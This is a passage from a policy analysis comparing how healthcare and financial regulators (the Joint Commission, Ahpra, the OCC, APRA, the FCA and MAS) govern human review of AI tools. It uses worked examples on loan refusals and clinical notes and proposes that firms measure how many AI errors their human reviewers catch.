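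The Joint Commission guidance is vague enough about human review that two competent managers could arrange it in completely different ways, or not at all. Ahpra's instruction to check AI-drafted notes is clearer, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check must be or how many missed errors are too many. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a more detailed model, in which hospitals track how often staff agree with wrong AI advice, how long they take to verify outputs and how many outputs they leave unresolved, and restrict a tool when reliance on it becomes unsafe. A hospital could add these measures to its own procedures without waiting for the Joint Commission.

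A reviewer for the certification can verify that a hospital has an AI register, a monitoring process and training records. These records are better evidence than the hospital's own assurance, but they don't show that a nurse would catch a misranked patient. Investigators can compare an Australian doctor's notes with other evidence, though usually only after a complaint. Inspectors would have almost nothing to check under the WHO's principles.

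Palmieri and colleagues point out that the Joint Commission hasn't made its AI guidance a requirement for accreditation. The certification is voluntary too, so a hospital that ignores both loses little unless a patient sues. Australian clinicians can lose their registration, but that penalty doesn't apply to the hospital that set their workload. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also writes the national standards that hospitals must meet for accreditation, so it could fill this gap by requiring human review in those standards.

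The Joint Commission and CHAI explain how AI fits with HIPAA and tell hospitals to use the FDA's reporting channels for regulated devices. Their guidance covers prior authorisation but doesn't mention that in California only a qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An organisation that handles prior authorisation for an insurer could follow the guidance fully and still break that law. Ahpra's guidance in Australia fits best with binding rules because it explains duties clinicians already have.

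Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that there is still little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. They cite a 2026 review that found 77 organisational frameworks for AI in healthcare, many with limited applicability in practice. This gap in evidence is a reason to test the frameworks, since the dangers they address are well documented.

### Large hospitals and small clinics

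A large teaching hospital can make up for most of these weaknesses itself because it has statisticians to test a tool, enough patients to test it on, and specialists with time for a governance committee. But nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, who expect smaller community hospitals to buy ready-made tools and trust the vendor's assurances. CHAI lists similar problems at community health centres, including small compliance teams, weak bargaining power with vendors, and high staff turnover that interrupts training. These clinics also tend to serve the patients most at risk from biased software.

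Small clinics also treat too few patients to check a tool's error rate quickly, and money alone won't solve that. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases. A clinic that uses the tool on 40 patients a month would need seven and a half months to collect them, and the vendor may have updated the software by then.

The Joint Commission tried to make its certification achievable for such organisations. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee, but dropped the idea because some hospitals have so few staff that the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Applicants can choose their own governance structure. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits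 it.

It is sensible to be flexible about committees, since a rural clinic doesn't need people in seven different roles to buy an ultrasound machine. Letting small clinics meet a lower standard for results is harder to justify, because a missed diagnosis harms their patients just as much. The Joint Commission could let each organisation choose its own method but require all of them to report how many planted errors their reviewers caught. A clinic with two doctors could do this in an afternoon with 20 old cases. The estimate would be rough, but missing 15 of the 20 errors would still show the doctors that they had a problem.

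Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of organisations should each evaluate the same AI tools. Hospitals can rely on state licensing bodies to vouch for new doctors' medical knowledge, but no such body exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would evaluate tools for everyone. The Biden administration supported that approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. The objection is that a coalition with many industry members could favour the dominant vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

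Shared testing would help small clinics most, but it could cover only the software. A laboratory can measure how often a note-taking tool invents an allergy and publish the result for every clinic in the country. Someone at the clinic still has to find out whether a doctor with 25 patients and no break reads each note before she signs it, and give her more time if she doesn't.

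## Finance: binding rules and what voluntary frameworks add

Banks are easier to check than clinics because examiners visit regularly and can ask how long an officer spent on each loan file. But bank supervisors mainly want banks to stay solvent, and a bank loses very little when its software wrongly refuses someone a loan. Separate, older laws protect the applicant, whether or not the bank uses AI.

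### Duties that apply whatever the technology

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it give applicants who are refused credit a right to the reasons. The lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

The lender must also give the real reasons for a refusal. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors it scored; if a person made the decision, they must be factors that person reviewed. This makes careless human review risky. Suppose software recommends refusing an applicant mainly because her credit history is short. The officer agrees after a glance and writes "insufficient income", which looks plausible from the file. The letter is then inaccurate, even if the refusal was right.

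The same act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Treating two similar applicants differently because of their sex is clearly illegal. The law is less settled on disparate impact, in which a neutral rule excludes one group more than another without a good business reason. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and that November the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation.

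Some states still enforce rules against lending discrimination. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services* (2025) describes a patchwork of state laws and guidance on algorithmic bias, so a national lender may face different rules for the same model.

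An American broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, even if software produced it. A broker who can't explain why the software chose a fund will struggle to show that she had that basis.

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, in the US generally within 30 days of detecting them. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties after prosecutors found that its automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume over six years. Analysts could not have caught suspicious payments that the software never examined. Banks also may not tell customers that they have reported them, so customers can't complain about the reports. A bank that uses AI to dismiss alerts therefore needs to check a sample of the dismissed alerts itself.

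Operational-resilience rules require financial firms to keep important services running when technology fails. The UK's have been in force since March 2022, the EU's since January 2025 and Australia's since July 2025. Under these rules, a bank that relies on AI to screen payments would need a fallback, which is advisable but not required for most other businesses.

### Personal accountability of senior managers in the UK

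The UK adds a duty on named individuals. Its senior managers regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A case unrelated to AI shows how this might work. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready.

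A manager could be in a similar position after accepting a supplier's accuracy figure for a lending model without testing it, or after relying on loan officers to catch the model's errors without measuring whether they do. The regime doesn't specify which tests are reasonable. It may also be unclear whether the head of lending, technology or risk is responsible for an AI tool. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

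Australia introduced a similar accountability regime for large banks in July 2018 and replaced it with a broader one in March 2024. The US has no close equivalent and relies more on examiners' findings.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The agencies asked banks to check whether a model's design made sense, whether it kept working as intended, and whether its predictions matched what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. These three requirements are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues later proposed for human oversight, but SR 11-7 applied them to the experts who test a model, not to the officer who uses its output.

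SR 11-7 was officially only guidance. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the guidance that the Fed calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says a "model" is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that don't use such theories. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually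 complex models.

The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because those technologies are new and changing quickly. As a result, SR 26-2 can apply to only part of a loan decision. For example, a language model might estimate an applicant's monthly income from her bank statements, and a conventional scoring model might then use that estimate. SR 26-2 covers only the scoring model, so validators could approve the score without checking where the income estimate came from.

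The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They still planned to do so in May, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

Reaction to the exclusion was mixed. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The commentator in American Banker agreed that a framework designed for conventional statistics didn't suit language models, but thought removing it without a replacement was risky. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) pointed out that banks still had to manage the risks.

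The OCC and the Federal Reserve didn't wait for a new text before asking banks about AI. By June, they were raising it in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Examiners asked banks what technical limits they had put on their systems, how they organised human review, and whether they could shut a system down in an emergency. They were mainly gathering facts and didn't require particular practices, but their questions gave banks a reason to make sure they had some human review.

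### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 covers much of what SR 26-2 left out. Its term "super intelligence", which in practice means AI, comes from an executive order issued that September. The OCC drafted the framework with AI assistance and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". The example in the last column of the table is an agent that gathers documents for mortgage applications.

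| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | Mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits, and when a person must review or suspend the system | The agent may request payslips but may not refuse anyone |
| Risk | What could happen if an output or action is wrong | A missing payslip leads to a wrongful refusal |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The agent cannot open the files of people who haven't applied |
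| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | The head of mortgages receives a monthly error report |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep working | Staff can assemble urgent files by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors recheck a sample of files |

Human oversight falls under both control and oversight. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the definitions, a human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the system carries it out. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how many actions it takes, and how easily staff can reverse them.

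A person on the loop must be able to intervene in practice, but the definition of a person in the loop mentions only review and approval. An officer who approves each refusal in two seconds arguably meets the in-the-loop definition. To check whether the officer could catch an error, an examiner would have to apply the test of practical ability from the on-the-loop definition.

The OCC also illustrates how a bank may sort uses into risk tiers, based on their possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Other factors include how well the bank can explain the system's outputs, how sensitive its data are, and what other systems depend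 on it.

This ranks uses sensibly and addresses a weakness in SR 26-2, which leaves out fixed rules even when they could do a lot of damage. But lowering the tier because of human oversight creates the same problem as CHAI's risk tool for clinics. A bank could add a hurried reviewer, move its lending tool down a tier, and use the lower tier to justify weaker controls. It would be safer to set the tier as if nobody were reviewing, and give credit for review only after testing the reviewers.

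Under this approach, an AI that recommends loan refusals would belong in a high tier because it uses sensitive data and a wrong refusal can make someone lose a house, and they may not find out in time to reverse it. A tool that drafts the loan committee's minutes would belong in a low tier.

### How much force the examiner framework has

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves and did not intend it to create expectations or enforceable standards. Its main principle is only that a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the possible consequences grow.

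Banks will probably pay attention to the guidance anyway. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks typically comply closely with such documents. Compliance officers who know what an examiner may look for have a reason to prepare answers. The OCC also allows examiners to cite its guidance, including in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct, although they may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it.

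Something similar may happen to a voluntary framework for financial services, with 230 control objectives, developed by a partnership between the US Treasury and industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that it will become "examination scaffolding", with examiners asking where the bank has implemented each control and who owns it. The same partnership produced a glossary of AI terms intended partly for bank examiners, according to Independent Banker.

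But American examiners now have less power to make a bank act on what they find. Their usual formal criticism is a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board. Under a joint rule by the OCC and the FDIC, they may issue one only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or for imprudent conduct with serious financial consequences. The conduct must have caused the bank material financial harm, or be reasonably expected to cause such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that the agency wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 2 November, two days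 before the OCC published its AI framework.

An examiner can make an informal "supervisory observation" about weaknesses that don't meet this standard. The bank doesn't have to show it to its board or act on it.

This limit matters a great deal for loan refusals. Suppose a bank's officers fail to correct 160 wrongful refusals a month, and each loan would have earned the bank $500. The bank loses about $1 million a year. A bank with $30 billion in assets might earn $300 million a year, so the loss is about a third of one percent of its profit and very unlikely to count as material harm to the bank, even though the refusal may be the year's most important decision for each of the 1,920 applicants. An examiner can only make an observation unless she can show that the refusals broke the law.

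Fair-lending law could fill the gap if examiners look for violations. The CFPB is mainly responsible for examining banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the OCC examiner who sees the weak review may not be able to cite it.

The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* that Comptroller Jonathan Gould is limiting how many days examiners may spend at a bank, so they may also lack time to check whether loan officers catch errors. That check requires going through files, which takes longer than reading a policy.

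The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the higher bar for examiners' criticism. She argues that it could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Supporters of the rule see it as a remedy for examiner overreach. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites the burden of officially nonbinding but influential findings. It expects the rule to change little unless supervisors' culture also changes.

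Both sides thus assume that informal findings influence banks. If they are right, the OCC framework will affect how banks document their human review and may lead some to improve that review. But the framework gives an examiner little leverage over a bank that does not act on the findings.

### The state examiners' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide to the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide may therefore reach more lenders than the OCC framework, although many of these banks are small and the largest banks mostly have national charters.

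A list of documents to request makes examinations more consistent, but every bank also learns from it what to have ready, and a bank can write a policy on human review in a day. An examiner could test whether the policy works by picking 20 refused applications and asking the officer to explain each one without looking at the AI's recommendation. This would take an afternoon and require no knowledge of how the model works.

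Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. That is a fair point about the methods, but examiners also need the time and authority to use them.

### Australia's firmer approach

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has been blunter than the American agencies. In late 2025 it examined how a group of the largest firms used AI, and in April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry about what it found.

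Firms were already trying or introducing AI in areas such as loan processing, insurance claims and fraud. Most recognised that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but APRA (2026) found that few had put governance into practice. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management and relied too much on vendors' presentations. Firms also tended to test a system once or check a sample, although a model's performance can decline between tests. Many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI.

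APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of AI uses, make someone accountable from design to decommissioning, train staff in AI's limitations, and have "human involvement for high-risk decisions". It also expects credible fallbacks where AI supports critical operations. If a firm fails to control its AI risks adequately for its size and complexity, APRA will take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement.

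The letter describes how APRA understands standards that already bind these firms, though it is not a new law. That gives it more force than the OCC framework, whose publisher says it sets no expectations. But the letter is hardly more specific about human oversight. APRA does not define a high-risk decision in it or say what the person involved must be able to do.

The two regulators also disagree about how to classify AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as a separate category of risk, while APRA criticises firms for treating it as "just another technology". The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics offers some support for APRA's concern, warning that classifying risks too broadly can create blind spots. It cites the early 2000s, when regulators and investors treated very different investments as equally safe because they all had AAA ratings.

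The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the OCC still wants banks to identify what AI adds to their credit, compliance and operational risks. This approach has some merit, since a separate AI department could approve a lending tool without understanding lending. But the credit team could check for bad loans and the compliance team could check the letters without either checking whether the officers who review refusals do it well.

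### Good practice in the UK and guidelines in Singapore

UK regulators have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, which it updated on 1 December. The examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from supervision, discussions with industry, and schemes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support.

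Managers can see from examples how a real firm applies a principle, and the FCA can add examples more quickly than it can change a rule. But an arrangement that suits a large bank may not suit a small lender, and the lender can't tell from an example which parts it can safely leave out. The binding duties come instead from the FCA's Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and from the senior managers regime, which makes individuals answerable. Both fit Bank of England officials' preference for overall accountability over approval of every AI output.

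In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, began consulting on guidelines for AI risk management. They are separate from IMDA's framework for agents, which covers businesses of every kind. The draft applies to all financial institutions and to all AI, including generative AI and agents, so it avoids the gap in SR 26-2.

Under that text, an institution keeps an inventory of its AI and rates each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how much people are involved. The rating determines how strict the controls should be, including those on fairness, explainability, testing and human oversight. MAS proposed a transition period of 12 months.

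Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. This approach falls between the OCC's disclaimer and APRA's threat of enforcement, and has the advantage of stating the consequences openly.

### One case: an AI that recommends loan refusals

Suppose a lender uses generative AI to read applicants' bank statements and recommend whom to refuse, and a loan officer must confirm each refusal. The officer's task differs considerably from one regime to another.

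| Regime | What it would ask of the officer's review | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Accurate, specific reasons, and equal treatment of similar applicants | Binding |
| SR 26-2 | Nothing, because it excludes generative AI | Guidance |
| OCC framework | No requirement, but an examiner may ask when she must review and whether she can intervene | Resource for examiners |
| APRA letter | Involvement in the decision if it is high-risk, and training in the AI's limitations | Expectations under binding standards |
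| UK financial rules | A review good enough for the firm to treat customers well and for a senior manager to show reasonable steps | Binding |
| MAS consultation text | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Guidelines |

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing. The applicant can get an explanation, give her point of view and ask for a review of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer confirm the automated result. The SCHUFA judgment also applies, as will the AI Act's duties once they take effect.

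Equal treatment is hard to achieve because the loan officer can introduce discrimination that the AI did not. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances. If officers overturn 12% of the men's refusals and 7% of the women's, 120 men and 70 women get loans, although the AI treated both groups alike. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices. A lender should therefore break down its override rates by group wherever the law lets it collect the data.

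Neither the lender nor its examiner can easily tell which refusals were wrong, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender can find out by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends $1,000 each to 200 of them and 60 repay nothing, it loses $60,000 but learns that the other 140 repaid. It can then check which of those 140 its officers had wanted to refuse. Lenders need to keep such loans small and affordable, because a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower.

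None of the texts in the table requires this kind of test. American credit law comes closest to specifying what the officer must produce, but a lender's letter could accurately explain a refusal that was still a mistake. For example, a lender's AI might refuse a self-employed electrician because her income varies too much from month to month, and the letter might give that reason, even though a competent officer might have seen from three years of tax returns that she could easily afford the loan.

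### The five suitability tests

The table assesses four of the texts mainly on human review. It leaves out the FCA's examples, which illustrate practice under other rules rather than set out their own framework.

| Test | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | APRA letter | MAS consultation text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fail for generative AI and agents | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Specificity | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial |
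| Verifiability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Consequence | Partial | Partial | Pass | Partial |
| Fit with binding duties | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

SR 26-2 is useful for testing a conventional scoring model, but it does not cover the person who reads the score. The OCC framework covers nearly everything, and it defines human control more clearly than most general frameworks do. But it is not specific enough, because it describes only what a bank "may" do, and two managers could reasonably follow it in very different ways. APRA and MAS at least tell firms that riskier decisions need human involvement or stronger oversight.

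All four can lead to records that examiners can inspect, such as inventories, test results and training logs, but none directs a firm to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

These regulators' texts are only a partial fit because the regulators are largely concerned with the safety of the institution. The texts can help a bank organise its use of AI, and the OCC reminds banks that AI doesn't change their legal obligations. But a bank could satisfy an examiner on all six pillars and still send applicants inaccurate reasons for its decisions.

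Banks have a good case for flexibility. An agent that moves money needs different controls from one that answers questions about opening hours, and a rule written for the systems of 2024 might fit neither. Detailed lists also take staff time away from work such as reviewing loans. If a community bank spent four hours a year gathering evidence for each of the 230 objectives in the Treasury-backed framework, it would need 920 hours, or about half of one employee's time.

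But banks also want clarity, and flexible texts provide less of it. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, complained to the White House that unclear regulation creates barriers. A bank that doesn't know what an examiner will accept may avoid a useful tool or pay for far more documentation than it needs. The American approach risks combining the drawbacks of both detailed rules and flexible guidance, since the OCC has published 16 components for examiners to consider but told banks that it doesn't expect them to assess themselves against those components.

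Critics who want firmer rules are right that guidance without consequences does little to change a bank that doesn't care. But banks treated SR 11-7 almost as a rule for 15 years and became good at documenting and validating models, yet the guidance barely addressed whether a loan officer could recognise a bad recommendation. A stricter version of the OCC framework could likewise improve documentation without improving human review.

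A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Regulators could let a bank choose its own method of human review, but require any bank that cites the review as a safeguard to report its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates. A bank that didn't want to measure those rates could stop citing the review and justify the AI by its performance alone. American regulators could start without a rule by asking for the rates in the request for information that they announced in April, which would at least show how many banks know them.
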